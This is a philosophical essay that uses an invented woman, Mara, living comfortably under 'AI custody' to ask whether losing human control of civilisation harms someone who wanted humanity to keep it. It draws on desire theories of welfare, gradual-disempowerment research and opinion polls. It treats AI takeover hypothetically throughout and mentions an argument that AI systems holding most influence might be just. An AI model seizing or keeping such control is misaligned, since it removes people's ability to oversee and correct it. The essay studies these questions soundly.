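# Does losing human control of the future harm an individual who wanted humanity to keep it?

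## What would it mean for the loss of human control to harm one person?

Desire theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many philosophers regard this as the leading account of welfare, and economists have used some version of it for most of a century. But people also want things that lie outside their own lives, such as the survival of a whale species or a dying language. Some want humans to keep deciding what becomes of human civilisation. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems took over those decisions, these people would not get something they wanted. The simplest desire theory implies that each of them would be personally worse off as a result, however pleasant her life was otherwise. Desire theorists disagree about whether desires for such distant things affect a person's welfare at all.

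### A comfortable life under AI custody

Take a woman called Mara. She is healthy, her friends live nearby, and she has no worries about money. She spends her mornings repairing old violins, which she enjoys. Nobody tells her whom to live with or what to believe. AI systems keep humans alive and provided for, and they make every decision that shapes civilisation, including which research goes ahead, what becomes of the land and the oceans, and whether to settle other planets. No parliament, company or dictator has any part in these decisions. Call this condition AI custody, and suppose that there is no realistic way back from it. Mara grew up before it began. She strongly wanted humanity to direct its own future, and she still does. She knows that she lives under AI custody, but most days she does not think about it.

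A second Mara has the same health, friends, work and freedom, but in her world humans make the large decisions. Is the first Mara's life going worse for her? The comparison is artificial, since a world run by humans might well give her worse doctors or a war, but holding everything else fixed isolates the effect of her wish going unfulfilled. If the first Mara is worse off, she is worse off in one respect, and custody could still be better for her overall.

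In philosophy, "worse for her" refers to a person's welfare, or well-being, which is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains this as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful to her as a means to something else. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* describes whatever lowers a person's welfare as bad for her or harming her, so asking whether custody harms Mara is the same as asking whether it lowers her welfare.

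Whether custody harms Mara is a separate question from whether it is bad for the world. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. He adds that once a mixed civilisation of humans and AI systems exists, it might even be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence, if they had moral status and greatly outnumbered us. Custody could therefore improve the world and still harm Mara, or be a catastrophe for the world without harming her.

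An act can also wrong someone without harming them. A stranger who walks through Mara's garden while she is away, and leaves no trace, wrongs her without making her life go any worse. The people who built the AI systems may have wronged her in a similar way, by handing over something that was not theirs to give. To keep morality out of judgments about welfare, the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) recommends imagining that you are the last person alive and have no duties to anyone. This works badly here because Mara's wish is about humanity, which is gone in the imagined case. A rougher test is to ask what a friend would regret about custody for Mara's sake alone, setting aside everyone else and all questions about who had the right to do what.

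The question is whether custody is bad for Mara apart from any distress it causes her. Distress makes a life go worse on almost any view, so if she lies awake grieving for human self-government, those nights count against her life. A pill could end her distress, but humanity still would not govern itself and she would still want it to, so the question would remain.

### What a desire theory counts

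Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonist theories, objective list theories and desire theories. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences ultimately matter, so custody harms Mara only through the bad nights it gives her. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Custody would harm Mara if being part of a self-governing species were on the list, but it would equally harm her neighbour, who never cared who was in charge. Only desire theories make the answer depend on what Mara herself wants.

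Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* states the simplest version of the desire theory of well-being, that getting what we want is good in itself for us and not getting it is bad in itself for us. Most desire theorists add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction benefits us and the more its frustration harms us. They agree less about whether it matters how long a person has had the desire.

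In the theory, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not, whatever she feels or knows. The word "satisfaction" is misleading here because it ordinarily means a feeling. If Mara wants her brother to be safe at sea, and he is, her desire is satisfied even while she is terrified for him. By the same rule, custody frustrates her wish for human self-government even while she is happily gluing a violin.

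There are two ways to judge a whole life by a person's desires. One is to add up the satisfactions and subtract the frustrations, weighting each by its strength. The other is to consider the person's desires about their life as a whole, and count as best the life they most want to lead. The two can rank lives differently, as Heathwood notes, because a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction. Mara might be such a person. Custody grants so many of her everyday wishes that it could score well on the first method, and she might still say that she would rather have had a harder life among people who governed themselves.

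The theory also needs a limit on which desires count. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel, so the snow does her no good. The usual remedy is to count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something in itself and not only as a means. Heathwood is not sure this remedy is harmless, because a father may want top marks on his son's report card only as a means, and yet the good report seems to be good for him. If Mara wanted humans in charge only because she expected them to look after people like her, she would be missing nothing she ultimately wanted, since Custody looks after her very well. The puzzle arises only if she wants human self-government for itself, as the case supposes she does. It is open to dispute whether real people want it in that way and would still want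 it if they knew all the relevant facts.

### Why tie a person's good to her desires at all?

Heathwood warns that direct arguments for a theory of welfare are scarce, since such a theory may be among the most basic claims about value. The best known comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who proposed in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Suppose someone enrols Mara in a chess club. Chess bores her and always will, however much anyone explains it to her. It is hard to believe that membership is good for her anyway. Since wanting a thing is the plainest way of being attracted to it, Railton's principle points towards a desire theory.

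According to Railton's principle, nothing is good for Mara unless it can attract her. It does not follow that everything that attracts her is good for her, so the principle does not settle her case. Someone could fully accept it and still hold that Mara's wish for humanity, however strong, concerns something other than how her own life goes.

Robert Nozick (1974) describes a similar case in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could plug in for life and choose all your experiences in advance. If how good a life is depended only on how it felt from the inside, plugging in would be an excellent idea. Most people dislike the idea, and according to the Happier Lives Institute, the main reason they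 give is that they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them. A desire theorist can easily explain this. Someone in the tank who wanted to write a novel has not written one, so her desire is frustrated even though she will never find out.

The experience machine is the strongest support that desire theories have for the claim that a loss can be bad for someone who does not feel it. Anyone who thinks custody harms a contented Mara needs that claim to be true. But the tank deprives a person of a novel and a friend that would have been her own, whereas Mara has her violins and her friends, and they are real. The experience machine gives us reason to think that a person's welfare depends on more than her experience, but much less reason to think that it depends on anything besides her own doings and relationships.

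Another argument does apply to desires about humanity's future. It begins with the modest idea that getting what you want is at least one thing that is good for you. The stronger claim is that it is the only one, and Heathwood thinks this claim holds up fairly well against counterexamples. Pleasure looks like a counterexample, but perhaps a pleasant experience just is one that you want to be having. If pleasure is instead only a certain kind of feeling, a person might be quite indifferent to it, and then it is no longer clear that having it is good for her. Friendship and knowledge also look like counterexamples, but nearly everyone wants them. If someone truly has no interest in either, it seems at least as plausible that they don't benefit him as that they do.

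Here the starting idea covers all desires, including Mara's wish for humanity. But the strength of an argument of this kind depends on how well it holds up against counterexamples, and the most damaging one concerns this sort of wish. In Derek Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger once, hopes the stranger will be cured, and never learns that it happened. The cure seems to add nothing to the life of the person who hoped for it. So the reasons for holding a desire theory make a good case that what Mara wants matters to her welfare in general, but they do not yet show that this particular desire does.

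### What Mara has lost

Bales's paper helps to say what custody takes away, because he divides human disempowerment into kinds that people often run together.

Domination is illegitimate power of one party over another, and not all power over someone is illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Bales also distinguishes the ability to control people from the use of that ability. Mara's custodians clearly have the ability, so they may dominate her in the weaker sense even though they leave her alone. Some political philosophers would call that objectionable in itself, because the custodians could interfere with her whenever they chose. This objection would apply equally to a woman who had never thought about humanity's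 future, so it doesn't depend on Mara's wish being frustrated.

Incapacitation means losing the power to build a decent life, which includes the ability to find food and shelter, form friendships, and do meaningful things. Mara still has all of these abilities.

Mara has lived through disenfranchisement, which Bales defines as humanity's lack of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His definition covers every way humans might have that influence, from democratic consultation to the whims of a single dictator, and under AI custody they have none of them. In the nearest case in his paper, which is milder, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it partly open whether to call this disempowerment, since he thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from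 the question of how bad the situation is. People in Mara's world lack even that degree of self-government and run only their households and friendships.

Disenfranchisement changes little for Mara in particular, since before custody she had only one vote among millions and no detectable effect on the course of civilisation. If she has suffered a serious harm, the loss of her own small share of power can hardly explain it. The large change is in humanity's position, and the case is hard because we have to explain how a change in the position of eight billion people could harm one of them.

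Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose their influence without any AI system plotting to take it. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, they argue, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. For over a century, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy. Once AI systems do the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These pressures also reinforce one another, because money buys political influence, which is then used to protect the money. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment,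 people live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income, and growth looks strong, while humans direct less and less of the economy. That is close to Mara's situation. However, they do not expect people to remain safe in this state, and warn that they might later struggle to obtain necessities or even die out. Mara's lasting comfort is an assumption of the case, not a forecast. The assumption is at least coherent, since Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment so that it can coexist with survival and material prosperity. On their account, delegating decisions to AI is not enough to make disempowerment permanent; humans must also have lost any realistic means of getting their influence back.

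### Running one's own life and wanting humanity to run its own

People who say that they do not want to lose control to AI may want to run their own lives, or they may have a collective desire, which is a desire about what humanity as a whole does or becomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and examines it separately for individuals, organised groups and humanity. By that definition, Mara is in control of her life, although humanity in her world is not in control of its future. When she decides to learn a new varnish, for example, she learns it.

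If custody had also taken over Mara's private life, it would clearly have harmed her. A woman who wants to choose her own work and cannot is worse off on any credible desire theory, because the desire is about her and its frustration affects her daily life. The question arises only for her collective desire, that humanity govern itself. This desire is distinct from wanting a say herself, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the AI systems consulted only Mara before every great decision and did as she asked. She would have more than a say, but humanity as a whole would not govern itself. Or suppose humanity governed itself through fair institutions while Mara lived on a remote island with no vote. Her collective desire would be satisfied without her taking part.

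Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions, acting through markets, culture and the competition of ideas. Mara cannot sensibly have wanted humanity to choose its future deliberately, because it has never done so. She must at least have wanted human beings to have the deciding influence on how civilisation goes, however untidy the process. She may also have wanted more, such as a fair process, in which case a human dictatorship would disappoint her too. Custody frustrates her wish whether she wanted only the minimum or something more.

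Whether its frustration makes her life go worse for her depends on which desires count towards welfare, and the main answers are these:

- Custody harms Mara, and harms her more the more strongly she wanted humanity to govern itself, because every intrinsic desire counts, whatever it is about.
- It harms her only if she would still want human self-government for itself once she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts.
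- It does not harm her in this way, because her wish is about humanity, and only desires about herself or her own life bear on her welfare.
- It harms her if she wants humanity to govern itself for her own sake, and otherwise it does not.
- It harms her to the extent that she has built her life around humanity's future, so that a lifelong campaigner for human self-government loses a great deal and someone with a passing wish loses little or nothing.
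- It harms her only while she is alive, knows what has happened and still cares.

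## Does every frustrated wish make the person who has it worse off?

On the unrestricted theory, custody harms Mara simply because she wants humanity to direct its own future and it does not. It makes no difference what the wish is about or why she has it. Many philosophers think that a desire theory cannot survive in such a bare form, but Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends it. He applies the simple desire theory to every desire without exception, so that each satisfaction is good in itself for the person and each frustration bad. Two further claims make the theory exact:

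- How good a satisfaction is, or how bad a frustration is, equals the intensity of the desire. If you want something with an intensity of 5, getting it is worth 5 to you and not getting it is worth −5.
- The value of a life for the person who lives it is the sum of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it. The same sum, taken over the desires she has during one year, gives the value of that year.

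On this theory, a person benefits from the combination of wanting something and getting it. If Mara wants her brother's boat to reach harbour and it does, what is good for her is that combination, not the boat's arrival in itself. So we can make someone better off either by satisfying the desires she has or by changing them to fit the way things already are.

### Mara's ledger

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that Mara has just four desires, all of them intrinsic, with these strengths:

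| What Mara wants | Strength | Under AI custody | Under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and company | 8 | +8 | +8 |
| To run her daily affairs | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| That humanity survive | 5 | +5 | +5 |
| That humanity control its future | 9 | −9 | +9 |
| Total | | 8 | 26 |

Custody costs her 18, which is twice the strength of the wish, because she has −9 where she would have had +9. (If a frustrated desire were only a missing benefit, as some theorists think, the entry would be 0 and the loss would be 9.)

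These figures are illustrative. Nobody has a scale for the strength of such desires, and a real person has thousands of them. The entries also overlap, since humanity cannot control its future unless it survives. But whatever numbers we choose, the theory implies that the size of the loss depends only on how strongly Mara wants human control. If her comfort and company mattered ten times as much to her, she would score 80 under custody and 98 under human control, and the gap would still be 18.

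Mara's total under custody is above zero in either case, so the theory implies that custody makes her life much less good than it would otherwise have been, but not that it makes her life bad.

### Strangers, atoms and the twenty-ninth century

The theory's main difficulty, the scope problem, arises because people have desires about almost everything. In the standard example, Parfit meets a sick stranger once and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit rejected the theory because he found this implausible.

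Lukas changes the example so that almost nothing connects Parfit and the stranger. Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover is fairly mild, and he soon forgets it. He never wanted to help with the cure or to find out whether it happened, and he has been dead for years when the stranger recovers. Lukas also takes odder cases from the literature, imagining that he wants people in the twenty-ninth century to flourish, the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. By his own theory, each of these would be good for him if it were true.

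Ordinary people have desires like these too. James Griffin, whom Lukas quotes, remarked that any moderately decent person wants people in the twenty-second century to be happy and prosperous. Leonardo da Vinci wanted humans to fly, and the Wright brothers fulfilled his desire centuries later. If that counts, the Wright brothers made Leonardo's life go better after his death, and Griffin suspected that a theory with this result had gone badly wrong. Such a theory would also mean that none of us could tell how well our own lives were going, because that would depend partly on how people fare in the twenty-second century.

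The problem also arises for desires about the people around us. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) asks whether it is good for me that other people enjoy themselves and achieve things, simply because I want them to. Barrett notes that many people find this hard to believe.

These cases usually appear together in a list, but they differ from one another, and Mara's wish differs from all of them.

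| What the person wants | Remote from her own life | Trivial | For the good of others | She never learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a stranger recover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| That the number of atoms be prime | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| That people in the 29th century flourish | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| That Napoleon's favourite colour was blue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| That humanity direct its own future (Mara) | Partly | No | Partly | No |

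Each of the standard cases has three of the four features, so changing one at a time helps show which of them causes our reaction. Heathwood points out that it seems more plausible that Parfit benefits if he learns of the stranger's recovery, which suggests that his ignorance explains much of our reaction to the original story. In the atoms case, the problem seems to be that the wish is pointless. Even if an angel told the man that the number was prime, we would struggle to say how that fact had benefited him, apart from the pleasure of hearing it.

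Mara's wish is not trivial, and she knows how things turned out. Her wish is closer to a desire for justice than to a desire for other people's good, which custody may be serving very well. Heathwood doubts that a theory of welfare should exclude such desires. He writes that people can care so much about justice that a just outcome is their heart's desire, and that it seems wrong to rule out any chance that it benefits them.

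Remoteness is harder to assess. Humanity could govern itself if Mara had never been born, so her wish does not require anything to be true of her. But she belongs to humanity and lives with the results of what the AI systems decide, while Parfit has no such link with the stranger.

We need a case that is remote but has none of the other features. Suppose a man has wanted since boyhood for a certain language to go on being spoken, though he doesn't speak it and no one in his family did. He reads that the last speaker has died, is sad for a week, and then gets on with his life. Apart from that week of sadness, it isn't obvious that he is worse off, but it is much less obvious than in Parfit's case that he isn't. The standard examples are therefore weaker evidence about Mara than they first seem.

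### Can Mara be worse off if nothing about her is different?

Another argument against the unrestricted theory, from Kagan (1992) in *The Limits of Well-Being*, does not rely on reactions to odd cases. Kagan argues that increasing a person's well-being means benefiting that very person, and so must change her intrinsic properties. These are the properties she has in herself, whatever is going on elsewhere. A scar on Mara's hand is an intrinsic property of hers, but living downstream from a mill is not. He adds that a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing can change her well-being without changing one or the other.

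(A typesetting error turned the claim about bodies into the claim that a person is a collection of mental states, and the journal had to publish an *Erratum*. The mistake matters. On the correct wording the argument leaves room for harms that a person never feels, so long as they happen to her body.)

Lukas illustrates the force of the idea by comparing two universes that differ by a single distant atom. The total number of atoms is prime in one universe but not in the other. A man who wants the total to be prime lives in both, with the same body, thoughts and days. The unrestricted theory implies that his life goes better in the universe with the prime total, although the only difference is an atom he will never come near. According to Lukas, Kagan concedes that he has no argument for his underlying idea, but finds it overwhelmingly plausible.

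Mara knows that AI systems make the large decisions, and if humans made them she would know that instead. Because her mind differs between the two worlds, Kagan's condition leaves open whether custody harms her. But if the AI systems had staged a convincing parliament, so that she still believed humans were in charge, her body and mind would be just as they would have been under human control. The argument then implies, oddly, that custody could not harm her at all.

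Some readers will accept that, but Kagan's condition has the same result for a businessman whom Thomas Nagel described. The man is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. But his wife and children despise him, his colleagues mock him behind his back, and they all hide it perfectly. His body and mind would be no different if the love and respect were real. Many people think that even so, he would be better off with a family that loved him, and they have to reject Kagan's condition.

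Lukas himself replies that Kagan has confused a person with her life. A person is probably a physical object, whereas a life is more like an event, and the two have different properties. Suppose Mara had an exact duplicate who was the only thing in her universe. The duplicate would repair no violins, have no friends and live in no town, so her life would be very different from Mara's. Living in a particular town is part of Mara's life even though it is not an intrinsic property of hers. Lukas thinks the same is true of what she wants and whether she gets it, since a thorough biographer would have to record both. If well-being is how good someone's life is for her, it can change when her life changes, even if she stays exactly as she was.

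The reply works better for Mara than for the man whose wish was about the number of atoms. Any biographer of Mara would mention that humans lost control of civilisation in her lifetime and that she had wanted them to keep it. The man's biographer would probably see no need to find out whether the number of atoms was prime. But a fact can belong in someone's biography, as her shoe size might, without making her life better or worse for her. Lukas has given a reason to reject Kagan's argument, but not yet a reason to think that Mara is worse off because her wish was frustrated.

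Kagan could also accept much of what Lukas says. In a footnote, he raised the possibility that being well off differs from having a life that goes well. In *Me and My Life*, he argues that philosophers have conflated the two and suggests that we may need different standards to judge them. He could then agree that custody makes Mara's life go worse but deny that it makes Mara worse off. Lukas would see no difference, because he equates well-being with how good the life is for the person. If there is a difference, someone who cares about Mara has to decide whether they want her to be well off or her life to go well, and Lukas's view does not help them decide.

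Lukas also rejects the argument that the satisfaction of Parfit's desire can't be good for him because the stranger's recovery has nothing to do with him. Lukas answers that the satisfied desire is not just the recovery but also Parfit's wanting it, so Parfit is part of it. This is correct, but it applies to any desire, since every desire is somebody's. It therefore can't show that a particular desire bears on anyone's welfare.

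### Why not simply leave some desires out?

Most desire theorists would rather restrict the theory than accept that the number of atoms matters to anyone's welfare. Lukas argues that the proposed restrictions either fail to exclude irrelevant desires or lose the theory's appeal, which is that it explains how a life can go badly without feeling bad. His main example is the deceived businessman. He also uses Joel Feinberg's story of Judy, who spends thirty years building an institution that promotes her ideals. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide the news from her. Lukas thinks it quite plausible that the collapse made her life worse for her.

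He says that counting only informed desires does not solve the problem, because Parfit might know everything relevant about the stranger and still want him to recover. Griffin had already made this point.

A rule that counts only desires about one's own life fails because it is too easy to rephrase a desire. Suppose Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire seems to be about his own life, but his welfare would still depend on whether the stranger recovers. Lukas admits that this may look like a verbal trick, but he replies that whoever proposes the rule has to explain what "about one's own life" means, and that he knows of no plausible explanation.

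Griffin suggested that a desire matters only if it is one of a person's central aims, as a wish for one's children to prosper is and a wish for a stranger's success is not. Lukas first shows that a strong desire need not be an aim. He intensely wants the Earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, but that isn't an aim of his, because he does nothing to bring it about. So perhaps a central aim is something that a person strongly wants to bring about and works towards. To test this, Lukas imagines that Parfit resolves to save the stranger. Parfit says some encouraging words to him, goes off to enrol in medical school, and dies. Years later the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a depression, takes his medicine and recovers, so Parfit has achieved his aim. Lukas sees no reason why anyone who thought the stranger's recovery irrelevant to Parfit in the original case should think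 differently about this one.

But in the chicken bone story, Parfit helped bring about the recovery, and it is natural to think that what a person accomplishes affects how well his life went. Lukas's example shows that it can be hard to say where accomplishment begins, but not that accomplishment makes no difference.

He has a better case against requiring the person to be aware that her desire is satisfied, because under that rule the businessman would gain nothing from real love. He also considers Heathwood's proposal to count a desire only if the person still has it when what she wants comes about. That would exclude Parfit's forgotten wish but not the wish about the atoms, since the man wants the total to be prime now, and it either is or isn't.

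Lukas acknowledges that he has examined only a few of the possible restrictions on which desires count. His arguments challenge anyone who wants to exclude some desires, but they do not show that every such restriction must fail.

### Small benefits that look like none

If no restriction works, the remaining option is to accept that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. Lukas recommends this and tries to explain why the conclusion seems so wrong.

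Lukas's explanation starts from the number of desires a person has, which may be millions over a lifetime. Most of them, including most of the strongest, concern the person's own body, work, family and friends. At any moment you want to keep breathing, you want an itch to stop, and you want the room to be less stuffy. Lukas pictures a sphere with a dense core of such desires and a thin outer region of desires about strangers and stars. A wish about a man you met once lies near the edge. Lukas thinks that whether it comes true makes a very small difference to how well your life goes, because you do care whether the man recovers. It is natural to conclude that it makes no difference at all, because nearly everything else you want is unaffected.

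This is a fair account of the mild version of Parfit's story, but it does not fit Mara's case. Her wish for human control is her strongest. Adding thousands of small desires about breathing and itches, all satisfied in both worlds, would make the gap a smaller share of the total but leave it at 18. Someone who feels that custody does not harm Mara cannot be mistaking a tiny harm for none, because the unrestricted theory implies that the harm is large.

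In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) raises a similar objection. Suppose Parfit enjoys meeting strangers and forms a strong desire about the life of each one. He never sees any of them again, and all his desires come true. He still seems to have gained little. But if Lukas's explanation is the only one available, the theory implies that he has gained a great deal.

Yu points to a desire that the story leaves out. People who want something to happen usually also want to know whether it has happened. Parfit presumably wants to know how the stranger is doing, and he never finds out. Suppose his wish for the recovery has a strength of 5 and his wish to know has a strength of 3. When the stranger recovers, Parfit gains 5 and loses 3, so he is better off by 2. If he had learned of the recovery, he would have gained 8. The same applies to the atoms and to Napoleon's favourite colour, since nobody can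 find out about either. According to Yu, we notice that the benefit is unusually small and conclude that there is none.

One might object that the loss comes too early to hide the gain. Parfit does not know the outcome from the day he meets the stranger, so his wish to know seems to be frustrated long before the recovery. Yu replies that the wish is conditional. Parfit wants to know whether the stranger recovers once there is a fact to know, and until then his wish is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Yu adds that even if this is wrong, Parfit gets 5 where he would ordinarily get 8, which could also mislead us.

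As a further test, Yu compares two versions of Parfit. One wants the stranger to recover but, unusually, has no wish to know whether he does. The other never forms any desire about the stranger. If the stranger recovers, Yu finds it plausible that the Parfit who wanted him to has a slightly better life.

The explanation is ingenious, but it covers only half of the problem. Lukas's opponents deny both that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit and that the stranger's death would be bad for him. If the stranger dies and Parfit never hears of it, then on Yu's numbers Parfit loses 5 because of the death and another 3 because he doesn't know about it, which leaves him worse off by 8. The hidden desire makes the harm larger, so it can't explain why we see no harm. The death is the relevant case for Mara, because custody frustrates her wish.

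Mara also knows who is in charge. If she has a wish to know this, with a strength of 3, it is satisfied in both worlds, so it adds 3 to both totals and the gap stays at 18. If Yu's explanation is right, her loss should be easy to see, since there is no ignorance to confuse us. We can also reverse Yu's test for her, by comparing her with a neighbour who never cared who was in charge but is otherwise just like her. Under custody, the neighbour scores 8 + 4 + 5 = 17, while Mara scores 8. Leaving aside any distress, is Mara's life really going less than half as well as her neighbour's because of a wish she seldom thinks about?

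Yu does not claim to have solved the problem. A person can want people centuries from now to flourish far more than she wants to know whether they will, and she may be willing to give much more time and money to helping them flourish than to finding out. The theory then implies that she benefits a great deal if they do flourish. Yu thinks many people could perhaps be persuaded that such desires matter a little to a person's welfare, but far fewer could be persuaded that they sometimes matter a great deal. Applied to Mara, the theory requires the stronger claim.

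### What it costs to accept the theory

Someone can accept Lukas's theory without contradicting himself, and in minor cases its implications are not hard to accept. If a man wants Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue, and it was, the theory implies that he benefits very slightly, which is not a serious problem. The implications become harder to accept as the desire gets stronger.

Suppose an enthusiast wants the number of atoms to be prime as strongly as Mara wants humans in charge. If the number is not prime, he too loses 18. This result is hard to believe. A defender of the theory can reply that almost nobody is like this, and Lukas says something similar about other bizarre cases, but the man's rarity does not make the result more believable. It is also awkward for anyone who hoped the theory would explain what is bad about custody for Mara. On this theory, her loss is large only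 because her wish is strong, and it makes no difference that the wish concerns the future of her own species.

Strong remote desires can also outweigh a person's desires about her immediate circumstances. Suppose humans keep control but Mara is lonely and uncomfortable, so her desire for comfort and company is frustrated. Her total is then −8 + 4 + 5 + 9 = 10. Under custody, with her friends and her workshop, it is 8. The theory therefore implies that she is better off lonely and uncomfortable in a world that humans govern. She might choose that life, and we might admire her for it. But a friend thinking only of what would be good for Mara would surely hesitate to choose it for her. One natural explanation is that Mara's choice would be a sacrifice, and desire theorists disagree about how well their theory can allow for sacrifice.

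The numbers above are invented, and someone could avoid this result by giving comfort and company a strength of 10, but the ranking would return if Mara's wish for humanity were stronger. With her other desires unchanged, a wish stronger than 17 would make her total under custody negative. Her life would then be bad for her on balance, even though she enjoyed her work, loved her friends and seldom thought about the wish.

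The theory also makes some large benefits very easy to get. Lukas intensely desires that the Earth stay in its orbit, and this desire is satisfied every day, so his theory implies that he constantly receives a large benefit. If a drug replaced Mara's wish for human control with an equally strong wish for AI custody, she would score 26 from then on, the same as if humans had kept control. Lukas accepts that coming to want what happens advances your welfare as well as getting what you already wanted. Many people who think that custody harms Mara would think that the drug made things worse.

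In return, the theory gives a simple explanation of why the deceived businessman is badly off, and its defenders don't have to say which desires count. These advantages matter a good deal if all the restrictions fail, but much less if even one of them can separate the businessman's wish for love from a wish about atoms, and the two don't seem hard to tell apart.

Lukas argues that a remote desire matters at least a little because we care about what it concerns. His critics doubt whether Mara's caring about human self-government is enough to make its loss a loss for her, and pointing out that she cares does not answer them. The unrestricted theory assumes that caring is enough, and the reply to the scope problem relies on the same assumption.

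Because caring is enough, the theory also counts Mara's wish as it is, without correcting for what she doesn't know. Lukas sets aside the objection that people often want things out of ignorance, as when a thirsty walker wants to drink from a stream he doesn't know is poisoned. Mara grew up hearing that humans had managed their affairs fairly well. Even if she would lose all interest in human control after a month of reading history, her wish has a strength of 9 today, and custody still makes her worse off by 18.

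## Is the wish for human control basic, and would it survive full information?

Before counting Mara's wish, most desire theorists would ask whether she wants human control for itself or only for what it brings, whether the idea really appeals to her, and whether she would still want it if she knew more. Two people can hold the same wish with the same conviction and differ on all of these points.

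### Protection or an end in itself?

There are many good reasons to want human control as a means to other ends. People who hold power can look after their own interests, switch off a machine that goes wrong, and drop a policy that fails. Once AI systems can do without human labour, people have little left to bargain with, so keeping control is also a kind of insurance. Someone who wants human control only for these reasons does not want it for its own sake.

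If Mara were like this, her wish would no longer be counted, since she is looked after under custody, and she would score 17 in either world. But if the AI systems had treated people well for ten years and might stop tomorrow, she would still lack the safety she wanted. Her complaint would then be about risk, and a reliable guarantee of continued good treatment would resolve it without giving humans back any power.

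Real motives are usually mixed. Perhaps two thirds of Mara's wish is a desire for protection, and only a third, with a strength of 3, is a desire for human control itself. She would then score 14 under custody and 20 under human control, so custody would lower her score by 6 instead of 18.

Some reasons for wanting human control look instrumental, but kind custodians could not satisfy them. Mara may want humans in charge because she wants humanity to have a certain dignity, which she thinks a species lacks if it lives by others' decisions. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a basic (intrinsic) desire as a desire for something for its own sake and not merely for something else that it will lead to "or otherwise realize". By that definition, Mara's basic desire is for humanity's dignity, and she wants human control only because it realises that dignity. Custody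 still frustrates her basic desire, because kindness cannot supply that sort of dignity. So whether Mara has a further reason for wanting human control matters less than whether custody could give her what she ultimately wants.

Someone who wants humanity to keep control could try to find out whether that wish is basic by imagining a perfect guarantee of good treatment and noticing whether she still minds losing control. This is harder than it sounds, because she may say she accepts the guarantee but still doubt it.

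### What people tell pollsters

In this example, we assume that Mara wants human control for its own sake. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans want humans to stay in control of AI, but they provide much less evidence about why.

About eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many want the government to make protecting the country's workforce a priority. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters put three statements about control to 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026:

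- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86 per cent agreed).
- Losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious danger, and Congress should see that it is dealt with (84 per cent).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (82 per cent).

All three statements treat control as a safety measure. A person can want an off switch only as protection against harm, so someone who would be content under kind custody could agree with all three. Fear of harm is common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 US adults in which most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

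*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, comes closer to separating the loss of control from its dangers. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and asked people to rate various consequences as reasons not to build it. Sixty-five per cent rated the replacement of human decision-making as at least a somewhat good reason, and 66 per cent said the same of the potential extinction of humanity. These percentages don't show that the two outcomes matter equally to people, because they don't distinguish between somewhat good reasons and stronger ones. Someone may also object to machines making the decisions because she expects them to decide badly.

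Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, a question that requires people to set at least some consequences aside. Of those asked, 49.5 per cent disagreed that it would be wrong. However, a person might think it acceptable to create AI and still want humans to govern, so the answers are weak evidence about wishes like Mara's.

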